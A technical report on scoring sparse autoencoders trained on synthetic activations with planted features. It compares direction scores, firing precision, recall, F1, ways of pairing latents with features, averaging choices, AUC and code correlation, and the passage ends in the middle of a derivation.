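# Scoring whether sparse autoencoder latents fire when their planted features are active

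## What is being scored: the encoder, the decoder and the planted features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model. An activation is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Single coordinates of that vector seldom have a meaning people can name. The sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or the colour red.

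Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can check a trained sparse autoencoder against one. Synthetic activations avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features. The experimenter mixes them into vectors, trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors alone, and then compares what it learned with the original features. The comparison covers which directions the autoencoder learned and when it uses each one, because an autoencoder can get either of these right and the other wrong.

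### The autoencoder

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on synthetic activations, write the standard design as two equations. For an activation $x$,

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The hidden units are called latents. The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each latent $j$ has its own row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the dot product of that row with the (shifted) input, plus a bias, is the latent's pre-activation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ turns the pre-activations into activations $f_j$, most of which are zero. A latent fires when its activation is above zero, and the vector $f$ is the code for that sample. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each latent also has a column $w_j$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and a firing latent adds $f_j w_j$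 to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while limiting how many latents are active. The average number active per sample is called L0.

These equations don't require a latent's encoder row to align with its decoder direction. Some training recipes initialize the two as copies of each other, but gradient descent then updates them separately.

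The main designs differ mostly in how they pick the latents that fire:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: a latent fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and training adds a cost proportional to the sum of all activations, which drives most of them to zero.
- TopK: on each sample, the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations fire.
- BatchTopK: in a batch of $n$ samples, the $n \times k$ largest activations survive, so one sample can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.
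- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold, below which its activation is zero and above which it passes through unchanged.
- Matryoshka: the firing rule is usually BatchTopK's, but training also requires the first few latents, then a longer prefix of the list, and so on, to reconstruct the input on their own.
- Matching pursuit: there is no encoder matrix; the procedure picks the latent whose decoder direction best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has made $k$ picks.

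With ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends only on its own pre-activation. With TopK, a latent can drop out of the code just because other latents were larger on that sample. BatchTopK selects latents across the whole batch during training, but *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaces that selection afterwards with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation kept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this stops an input's code from depending on what else is in the batch. A firing score for a BatchTopK autoencoder therefore measures a slightly different rule from the one used in training.

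### Planting the features

The recipe for synthetic data is short. The experimenter fixes $N$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ of unit length, usually at random. For each sample, the experimenter draws which features are active (the sample's support), draws a coefficient $c_i$ for each active feature, sets all the other coefficients to zero, and adds up:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b,$$

where $b$ is an optional constant offset. The autoencoder trains on $x$ only. The experimenter keeps the directions and the coefficients.

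The way the synthetic data are generated affects what a firing score can mean. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly work with 16 features in 8 dimensions, exactly three of them active at a time, and draw the coefficients from a standard normal distribution. A feature's coefficient is therefore negative on about half of its active samples, and no single ReLU latent can match it there, however good its encoder, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, avoid this by drawing positive coefficients from a log-normal distribution with mean 1. Their data are also far larger, with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and about 60 active per sample.

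Chanin and Garriga-Alonso try hardest to imitate a language model. Their standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on an average sample. They draw correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and activate a feature when its number passes a threshold set to give that feature the desired frequency. The probability of activation ranges from 0.4 for the most common features to 0.0005 for the rarest, before the rules that follow are applied. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is (as "golden retriever" implies "dog") and siblings exclude one another. An active feature's coefficient is drawn from a Gaussian with a mean between 4 and 5, cut off at zero, and a child's coefficient also scales with the strength of its parent.

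They recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents on these data, arguing that autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. Three quarters of the planted features then have no latent to themselves, so the autoencoder cannot recover all of them perfectly.

### Superposition

Almost all of these recipes plant more features than there are dimensions. This imitates superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $D$ dimensions has at most $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with $N > D$ features, some pairs of feature directions must overlap, meaning that their dot product is nonzero.

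Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the minimum amount. For unit-length directions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N(N-D)}{D}, \qquad \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-D}{D(N-1)}}.$$

To prove the left-hand bound, we put all the dot products in an $N \times N$ table. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to $N$, and at most $D$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least $N^2/D$, and it equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal from this sum leaves the overlap.

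For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the right-hand bound is about 0.035. Random directions overlap more than this optimum, and in the SynthSAEBench configuration a feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.15. Dozens of features are active at once, so a latent's input includes many small contributions from features other than its own. These contributions are called interference.

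Superposition also means that $x$ alone does not determine which features produced it. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three features are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, so no encoder could distinguish this sample from one on which nothing is active. More generally, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients add up to the same activation. If only a few features are active and the directions are not too closely aligned, however, just one sparse set of coefficients fits. Finding it still takes a nonlinear procedure, even though the data are a weighted sum. The encoder attempts this with one matrix multiplication followed by a selection rule.

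### Directions and firings

Comparing a latent with its planted feature means checking both whether the decoder direction $w_j$ matches $d_i$ and whether the activation $f_j$ follows the coefficient $c_i$ from sample to sample.

The usual measure for directions is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over pairs. In the version that Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define, with $L$ latents,

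$$\text{direction score} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|w_j \cdot d_i|}{\|w_j\| \, \|d_i\|},$$

where $M$ is the one-to-one pairing of features with latents that makes the sum as large as possible. A score of 1 means that every paired direction is exact. The bottom of the scale is somewhat above zero, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions even an arbitrary vector will usually find one at a cosine of about 0.15. The absolute value also gives full marks to a latent that points exactly the wrong way.

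$W_{\text{dec}}$ is the only part of the autoencoder in this formula, so replacing the encoder with random numbers would not change the direction score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes a control that shuffles a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. The set of directions is unchanged, so the best pairing gives the same direction score, even though nearly every latent now adds a direction unrelated to the inputs it fires on.

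Checking the activations also requires the recorded coefficients. The simplest check treats the latent as a yes-or-no classifier for its feature. Firing precision is the fraction of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active, and firing recall is the fraction of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. One can also check whether the latent's activation strengths agree with the feature's coefficients.

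How much the firing matters depends on what the latent is used for. Suppose a latent in a language model has exactly the right decoder direction for French text, but fires on only two thirds of French passages and also on a fair amount of Spanish. These errors don't affect someone who adds the direction to the model's activations to push its output towards French, because doing so doesn't use the encoder. But if someone uses the latent to find French documents, they will miss a third of them and pick up some Spanish ones.

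Most interpretation of latents treats them as detectors. People name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires. In the automated version, one language model writes a label for the latent and a second model uses the label to predict whether the latent will fire on new text. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) assigns each human-annotated concept to the latent whose on-off pattern classifies it best. These methods all depend on when the encoder makes a latent fire, which a direction score does not measure.

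### From directions to firings

Early tests compared only directions. In 2022, researchers at the company Conjecture posted an interim report on taking features out of superposition, which did much to start the current work on sparse autoencoders. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with unequal frequencies, some correlation between features, and coefficients drawn uniformly between zero and one. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. They measured success by mean max cosine similarity, which is the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest decoder direction, averaged over the planted features.

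The researchers were mildly surprised that this very simple method recovered the planted directions almost completely, over penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input well and still miss the features. Unlike with one-to-one pairing, having several copies of the same feature in a dictionary does not lower the score on their measure, a weakness they acknowledged. The measure also uses only the cosine between directions, not the activations, so it cannot be used to detect activations of the wrong size. One of the researchers later commented under the post that the L1 penalty probably makes activations systematically smaller than the correct coefficients.

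Later work continued to use the recipe and to score directions. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) builds on the 2022 data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also scores directions, with much worse results. On 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained between 67 and 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has recovered the planted directions, or that its latents fire when the planted features are active.

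O'Neill and colleagues were early to assess the quality of the codes and the dictionary separately, and scoring both became fairly common in 2026. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso grade every latent as a classifier for its planted feature, alongside the direction score. Chanin's audit uses the same two measurements as its ground truth, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports recovery of both the dictionary and the support on SynthSAEBench data.

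### Three things called MCC

These papers name their scores inconsistently. Song and colleagues call the direction score the "mean correlation coefficient", or MCC, a name they take from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso follow them. Choi and colleagues use MCC to mean "mean coefficient correlation", which measures how well each latent's activation correlates with its feature's coefficient across samples, and so scores the codes. They call the decoder cosine DCS. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also use MCC for recovered codes. O'Neill and colleagues apply one formula, under one name, to both codes and dictionary vectors, so readers need to check which of the two each reported number measures.

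MCC is also the standard abbreviation for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises how well a yes-or-no classifier agrees with the truth. A latent that either fires or stays at zero is such a classifier, so a paper could properly report that MCC as well.

An MCC of 0.9 may be a score for a dictionary, a set of codes or a classifier, and a high score for one does not guarantee a high score for the others. To avoid confusion, this report does not use the abbreviation. "Direction score" means the average cosine between decoder directions and planted features. "Code correlation" means the Pearson correlation, across samples, between a latent's activation and its feature's coefficient, averaged over pairs. The report writes out "Matthews correlation coefficient" in full.

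## Pairing latents with features and computing firing precision and recall

A firing score compares whether a latent fired with whether a planted feature was active, across the same set of samples. Computing it requires choosing how many samples to draw, which feature to pair with which latent, and what counts as firing. Thousands of these scores are then averaged into one, which requires choosing how to average them. Any of these choices can change the result a lot, so two papers that both report an F1 may have measured different things.

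### Drawing the samples

The experimenter generates new samples from the synthetic model that produced the training data and records the coefficients of their planted features. There is no reason to reuse training data, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator makes about 300,000 samples a second on one data-centre GPU. The autoencoder then encodes the new samples in its final form, with whatever fixed threshold it will have in use.

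A feature should count as active only if its final coefficient is positive ($c_i > 0$). When the data has a hierarchy, the SynthSAEBench generator draws an on-off value for every feature before it applies the rules about parents and siblings, which can switch some features off. A feature switched off this way adds nothing to the activation, so no encoder could detect it, and counting it as active would unfairly lower every latent's recall.

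The number of samples needed depends on the rarest feature to be scored. If a feature is active on $n$ samples and the latent's true recall is $R$, the measured recall has a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. For a recall of 0.9, that is 0.06 with 25 active samples and 0.02 with 250. In their documentation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 500,000 evaluation samples, on which each of their rarest features appears about 250 times. The same formula gives the standard error of precision if $R$ is the true precision and $n$ is the number of firings, so a latent that seldom fires has a noisy precision even if its feature is common.

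Testing two features at once takes far more data than testing one. One test in Chanin's audit required pairs of features that were active together at least 100 times in 60,000 samples. He had to exclude features outside the 4,096 most common because they were almost never active together.

An average over 4,096 latents is much less noisy than any one latent's score, so an evaluation set can be large enough to give a reliable average but too small to show which latents misfire.

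### Pairing each latent with a feature

Training does not put the latents in any particular order, so the experimenter has to work out which latent goes with which feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this with the decoder. Latent $j$ goes with the feature whose direction is closest to its own decoder direction,

$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where both vectors have unit length. Each latent gets its partner independently of the others, so several latents can share a feature and many features can have no latent. The direction score they report next to F1 uses a one-to-one pairing instead. The two headline numbers for one autoencoder can therefore rest on different pairs.

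Another option is to ignore the decoder and pair each latent with the feature whose coefficients correlate best with its activations, or with the feature it classifies best. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did something similar with models that predict moves in chess and Othello. They had no planted features, but they knew the board state at every move, so they could label each position with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, they took the F1 score of the latent that classified it best, and they called the average of these scores "coverage".

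The firing score can also use the one-to-one pairing from the direction score. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses this pairing on SynthSAEBench data. It allows only positive cosines, so a latent that points directly away from a feature cannot pair with it.

All these rules usually agree when a latent's encoder and decoder have learned the same feature. They disagree when the encoder detects the right feature but the decoder has learned a different one. For example, suppose two unrelated features, A and B, are each active on 1,000 of 100,000 samples. A latent fires on exactly the 1,000 samples where A is active, but its decoder direction is B's. B is active on about 10 of those samples by chance.

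| Pairing rule | Partner | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation correlation | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decoder cosine, sharing allowed | B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Decoder cosine, one to one | B, or a leftover feature if another latent fits B better | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The first row correctly shows that the encoder detects A perfectly. The second row scores the latent as a whole, and correctly penalises it for adding B to the reconstruction when it detects A. If we instead pair each feature with a latent by cosine similarity, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does when it scores directions, A is paired with some other latent and will probably look undetected.

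Chanin's control, which shuffles the decoder directions among the latents, creates the same situation on a large scale. He also built it from an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B and ran it through SAEBench, the standard test suite for such autoencoders. On the tests that use only the latents' activations, the shuffled version scored almost the same as the original. Sparse probing, which trains a small classifier on a few latents, gave 0.857 against 0.858, and automated labelling gave 0.790 for both. The RAVEL test also uses the decoder, because it edits the model's activations to change one fact about an entity without changing the others. Its score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, about the same as for an autoencoder with random weights.

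A firing score that pairs latents with features by activity would also fail to detect the shuffling, while one that pairs them by decoder direction would fall almost to zero. This difference matters for interpreting the SynthSAEBench F1. Chanin describes it as matching each latent to its "best-correlated" feature, which sounds like pairing by activity, but the formula in the benchmark's paper uses decoder cosine.

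Smaller decoder errors don't affect the score. Suppose A and B are perpendicular, and the latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with A and 0.6 with B. Decoder pairing still selects A, and the F1 is still 1. If the cosines are swapped, decoder pairing selects B and the F1 drops to 0.01. This tolerance is useful because imperfect directions are normal when there are fewer latents than features. Chanin describes an example in a comment under his post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, which is about using an AI agent to design better autoencoders for SynthSAEBench. A 4,096-latent decoder trained on the features' true activations, as though the encoder were already perfect, had a direction score of only about 0.87.

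When latents are paired with features by activity, the pairs should be chosen on one batch of samples and scored on another. Otherwise, with 16,384 features to choose from, a latent can match one well by chance. For example, a latent might fire only once in 10,000 samples. About 34 features are active on that sample, and one of them may be so rare that it is active on only five samples in the whole set. As a detector of that feature, the latent then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Decoder pairing doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't use the samples.

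Pairing latents with features by their activity on a separate batch seems better for judging the encoder by itself. Pairing by decoder direction makes more sense if people will identify a latent by its firings and then use its decoder direction to change the model's behaviour, because they need the two to match. Both pairings take little compute, and any latent whose partner differs between them is worth examining.

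### Deciding what counts as firing

The simplest rule, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. This makes sense because every positive activation, however small, adds to the reconstruction. Under this rule, a latent with many weak false positives scores as badly as one with the same number of strong ones.

Other researchers set a cut-off above zero. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), which also uses the chess coverage score, writes the rule as

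$$f_j(x) > t \cdot f_j^{\max},$$

where $f_j^{\max}$ is the latent's largest activation and $t$ lies between 0 and 1. With $t = 0.2$, activations below a fifth of the maximum don't count as firing. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best coverage, which was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* instead selects the best latent and the best $t$ separately for every property. That can only raise the score, so the two versions of coverage aren't quite comparable. A cut-off of this kind also moves with the size of the evaluation set, because the maximum tends to be larger over more samples.

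If the cut-off is chosen to maximize F1, the score measures the best detector that can be made by thresholding the latent's activations, rather than the encoder as it stands. Zero is normally one of the candidate cut-offs, so tuning cannot lower the F1 on the samples used for tuning, and a fair score needs a separate batch. If tuning raises the F1 a lot, the latent's activations separate samples where the feature is active from those where it is inactive well, but the latent's own threshold is too low.

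The reverse fault, in which a latent misses some of its feature's appearances, does not show up this way. If a latent misses a third of them, its activation is exactly zero on those samples, as it is on tens of thousands of samples without the feature, so no cut-off on the activations can tell the two groups apart. Checking whether a lower threshold would have caught the missed appearances requires the pre-activations. For a TopK autoencoder, it also means ignoring the comparison between latents that determined which of them fired.

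The SynthSAEBench paper compares autoencoder latents with logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the true labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe to detect each of the 4,096 most common features. For each probe, they tried 499 cut-offs on 200,000 validation samples and kept the one with the highest F1. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88 with its cut-off at zero. They attribute the gap to a limitation of current autoencoders, which may well explain much of it, but some could come from tuning only the probes' cut-offs. Tuning the latents' cut-offs as well would show how much.

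### Precision, recall and F1

Once the pairs and the cut-off are fixed, four counts describe how a latent's firing overlaps with its feature's activity. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 of 100,000 samples, while its latent fires on 1,500 samples, including 900 where the feature is active.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
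| Latent silent | 100 | 98,400 | 98,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Write $TP$ for the 900 correct firings, $FP$ for the 600 false alarms and $FN$ for the 100 misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{900}{1500} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{900}{1000} = 0.90,$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{1800}{2500} = 0.72.$$

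Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the guide to the synthetic-data tools in the open-source library SAELens, uses the same definitions. The library's evaluation function returns all three scores, L0, and the number of dead latents, which never fire on the evaluation samples.

Accuracy, the share of samples on which the two records agree, is not useful here because a latent that never fires would score 0.990. A latent that is wrong on two out of five firings scores only slightly higher, at 0.993 (99,300 out of 100,000 samples).

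F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a feature is active on 1% of samples, a latent that fires on every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The arithmetic mean of the two is 0.505, but the F1 is 0.02.

In the second form of the F1 formula, the denominator is the number of firings plus the number of active samples, so a latent that fires more or less often than its feature is active cannot get a perfect F1. For example, a latent that fires on 1,500 samples, including all 1,000 where its feature is active, has an F1 of 2,000/(1,500 + 1,000), or 0.80.

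F1 alone doesn't show whether a latent fires too much or too little. A precision of 0.60 with a recall of 0.90 gives an F1 of 0.72, and so does a precision of 0.90 with a recall of 0.60. Reporting both precision and recall does show it, because recall divided by precision is the number of firings per appearance of the feature, which is 1.5 in the first case. The Matthews correlation coefficient has the same limitation as F1, since for rare features it is close to the square root of precision times recall, or about 0.73 in both cases.

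### Rare features and false alarms

Precision depends on how common the feature is, even if the latent's behaviour stays the same. Let $p$ be the share of samples on which the feature is active, $R$ the recall, and $\text{FPR}$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of inactive samples on which the latent fires. Out of $n$ samples, the feature is active on $np$, and the latent catches $npR$ of them. The feature is inactive on $n(1-p)$ samples, and the latent fires on $n(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ of those. Precision is the correct firings divided by all firings, and $n$ cancels:

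$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

A latent with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent has a precision of 0.91 if its feature is active on 1 percent of samples. If the feature is active on only 0.05 percent of samples, like the rarest in SynthSAEBench, precision drops to 0.32, because correct firings become twenty times rarer while false alarms stay about as common. Restoring precision to 0.91 at the same recall would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005 percent.

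An average F1 is hard to compare across datasets because precision depends on how common the features are. Making every planted feature half as common will lower precision even if each latent keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. Reporting the false-alarm rate as well would let readers separate the effect of feature frequency from changes in the latents' accuracy. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* takes a simpler approach and reports a separate F1 for the least common quarter of the features.

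An uninformative latent can get a substantial F1 on a very common feature. If the feature is active on a fraction $p$ of samples, a latent that fires on every sample has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The most common SynthSAEBench features are active on up to 40 percent of samples, and at that rate the latent would score 0.57. Shi and colleagues point out a similar problem in the board-game studies. A related score for board properties was 0.52 at the first layer of a chess model, where probes find little information about the board. The properties included pieces on their starting squares, which are often easy to guess.

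The samples also need to contain features at their natural frequencies. Some tests use balanced sets, half with the feature and half without. This sets $p = 0.5$, so the latent with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent has a precision of 0.999, whatever its feature's real frequency. Chanin used balanced sets for the synthetic version of sparse probing in his audit. With 16 latents per classifier, nearly every trained autoencoder got above 0.99 accuracy on single features, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The balanced sets are probably part of the reason the accuracies were so high.

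### Averaging over latents, features or firings

An autoencoder with 4,096 latents has 4,096 F1 scores, and there are several reasonable ways to turn them into one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the mean over all latents, giving dead ones the same weight as the rest. A dead latent's precision is zero divided by zero, which software usually sets to zero. The second form of the F1 formula gives zero without this convention, because the latent has no correct firings and misses every appearance of its feature. If a tenth of the latents are dead and the rest have an average F1 of 0.88, the overall F1 is 0.79. Leaving out the dead latents would raise the same autoencoder's score to 0.88, so a training method could score higher by killing its worst latents. It seems better to include them and state how many there are.

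Whether a latent counts as dead can depend on the sample size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over a million samples and found that the apparently dead latents in some of their sparsest autoencoders did fire, but far too rarely for this test to detect.

This average doesn't reveal duplicate latents. If ten latents all detect the same feature perfectly, all ten get an F1 of 1, even though nine are redundant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features paired with latents, divided by the number of latents. In the published SynthSAEBench results at an L0 of 25, uniqueness ranges from 0.83 for matching pursuit to 0.999 for Matryoshka autoencoders. A uniqueness of 0.83 means that 4,096 latents are paired with about 3,400 different features. With a one-to-one pairing, only one of the ten duplicates is paired with the feature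 they all detect. The other nine are paired with features they don't detect and score close to zero.

An average over latents leaves out features that have no latent. An average over features includes them, counting each planted feature once and scoring those with no latent as zero. This is the right average for measuring how much of the data's structure the autoencoder can detect. But if there are fewer latents than features, even a perfect autoencoder gets a low score, so one has to say which features the average includes.

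One can also add up the correct firings, false alarms and misses across all pairs and compute a single precision, recall and F1 from the totals. This pooled version counts each firing equally, so common features dominate the scores.

The differences can be large. For example, an autoencoder's 4,096 latents could perfectly detect the 4,096 most common SynthSAEBench features. An average sample has about 34 active features, and about 25 of them are among those 4,096.

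| Average | What counts equally | F1 of the imaginary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Over latents | Each latent | 1.00 |
| Pooled over firings, all features | Each firing or miss | 0.85 |
| Over all 16,384 features | Each feature | 0.25 |

Pooled precision is 1 because there are no false alarms, and pooled recall is 25/34, or 0.74. Together they give the 0.85. The average over features is low because 12,288 features have no latent.

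A feature adds little to any of these averages when several latents divide it between them. Suppose three latents each fire on a different third of a feature's appearances and never at any other time. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50. But treating the feature as present whenever any of the three fires would give a precision and recall of 1.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this with a second score, board reconstruction. On a training set of 1,000 games, they found all the latents that identify a board property with a precision of at least 0.95. On new games, they predicted the property whenever any of those latents fired. According to Shi and colleagues, the best chess autoencoders score 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction. Combining latents may explain much of the gap, but the two scores can also be averaged differently. In *From States to Dynamics*,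 a study of a model trained on Othello games, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) average coverage over properties but pool the counts for board reconstruction.

### Scores that need no cut-off

Some scores need no cut-off because they use how a latent's activations rank the samples. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from high to low. Cao and colleagues explain that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. They use AUC to detect illegal moves from the size of the change in the model's activations between consecutive moves, a quantity with no natural cut-off. A latent has a natural cut-off at zero, which AUC does not use.

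AUC also doesn't depend on how common the feature is. The latent with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent has an AUC of about 0.97 whether its precision is 0.91 or 0.32. For rare features, even an AUC very close to 1 allows many errors. At an AUC of 0.9999, an average positive sample ranks below one in 10,000 negatives, which is about 100 negatives if the feature is active on 500 samples out of a million. The logistic regression probes of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had an average AUC of 0.9999 and an accuracy of 0.9998, both nearly perfect, but their average F1 was 0.974.

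Sparse probing has a similar weakness, because the classifier it trains can learn its own cut-off for each latent. Chanin gives this as a reason why sparse probing doesn't penalise latents that fire too often. Across his 35 trained autoencoders, the accuracy of single-latent probes had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the direction score, but only 0.31 with F1.

Average precision is more sensitive to false alarms. To compute it, we sort the samples from highest to lowest activation, calculate the precision up to and including each sample where the feature is active, and average these values. Guessing gives about $p$, the feature's frequency, so average precision takes rarity into account, but it doesn't test the latent's own threshold.

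The latent with 900 correct firings and 600 false alarms shows how the scores differ. Its four counts don't include firing strength, so they are the same whether every correct firing is stronger than every false alarm or the two groups are equally strong on average and completely mixed in the ranking.

| Score | Correct firings all stronger | Strengths mixed |
|---|---|---|
| F1, cut-off at zero | 0.72 | 0.72 |
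| F1, best cut-off | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |

AUC hardly distinguishes the two versions, because 600 false alarms are a tiny part of 99,000 inactive samples. Average precision and F1 at the best cut-off both separate them clearly, because a higher threshold would remove all the false alarms in the first version but would not help the second. An average precision of 0.90 could still make the first version look nearly perfect, even though two in five of its firings are false at its actual threshold. F1 at a threshold of zero should therefore be the main score, with average precision reported alongside it to show whether a different threshold would help.

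## Scoring magnitudes and whole active sets

Firing precision and recall don't measure how strongly a latent fires. If a feature is active with a coefficient of 5 and its latent fires at 0.1, the firing counts as correct, even though the latent adds almost none of the feature to the reconstruction. Both scores are also computed for one latent at a time, so they don't show how often the autoencoder fires the right set of latents on a sample. Code correlation takes strength into account, and support scores compare all the latents that fire on a sample with all the features that are active on it.

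### Code correlation

Code correlation uses every evaluation sample, including the large majority on which both the latent's activation and the feature's coefficient are zero. For one pair it is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f_j, c_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(f_j)\,\operatorname{Var}(c_i)}},$$

which is 1 only if the activation is an exact linear function of the coefficient, with a positive slope.

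Papers agree on the Pearson correlation but differ in whether they square it and how they find the best pairing. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) gives the standard recipe from independent component analysis: choose the pairing that maximizes the average absolute correlation, and report that average. According to the paper, several recent implementations square the correlation, which would turn 0.8 into 0.64. O'Neill and colleagues follow the standard recipe but approximate the best pairing greedily when the numbers of latents and features differ. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also pair by correlation.

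Choi and colleagues instead pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then correlate their activations. To check whether the pairing method mattered, they compared autoencoders trained from different random starts on activations of CLIP, an image model, pairing latents once by decoder direction and once by the images on which they were active. The correlations differed by at most about 0.02, and the ranking of the seven methods stayed the same.

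The absolute value makes little difference for ordinary sparse autoencoders, because signals that are usually zero and never negative can't have a strong negative correlation. For example, two signals that are each on for 1 percent of samples, at constant strength and never together, have a correlation of about -0.01.

Correlated features are a bigger problem. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the score on codes they constructed directly, so that training could not cause any of the errors. When the true factors were strongly correlated, codes that mixed several factors scored as high as 0.97. Planted hierarchies can have a similar effect. Suppose a parent feature is active on 4 percent of samples and its child on half of those. A latent that fires whenever the parent is active has a correlation of 0.70 with the child, even though it can't distinguish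 which of those samples contain the child.

Joshi and colleagues also found that random codes score above zero when there are many latents to choose from, and that this inflation grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln L / n}$ for $L$ latents and $n$ samples. For 4,096 latents, that is about 0.13 on 1,000 samples and 0.006 on 500,000. Sparse codes probably need more samples than this formula implies, because a rare latent fires on only a few of them.

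Barin-Pacela and colleagues warn that one cannot tell from a low code correlation whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault. This is clearly true of per-sample inference, which uses the dictionary to find the code. In an ordinary autoencoder, however, the decoder affects the activations only through training. If latents are paired with features by activity, shuffling the decoder directions after training therefore changes neither the code correlation nor the firing score.

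### How much of the score is timing

A latent can get a very high code correlation without measuring strength at all. Suppose a feature is active with probability $p$, and its latent fires at exactly the right times but with random strengths. When both are on, the coefficient and the activation are independent draws from distributions with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Otherwise both are zero. Then

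$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[c] = pm, \qquad \mathbb{E}[fc] = pm^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] = p(m^2 + s^2).$$

The covariance is $pm^2 - p^2m^2 = p(1-p)m^2$, and each variance is $p(m^2+s^2) - p^2m^2$. Dividing one by the other cancels a factor of $p$:

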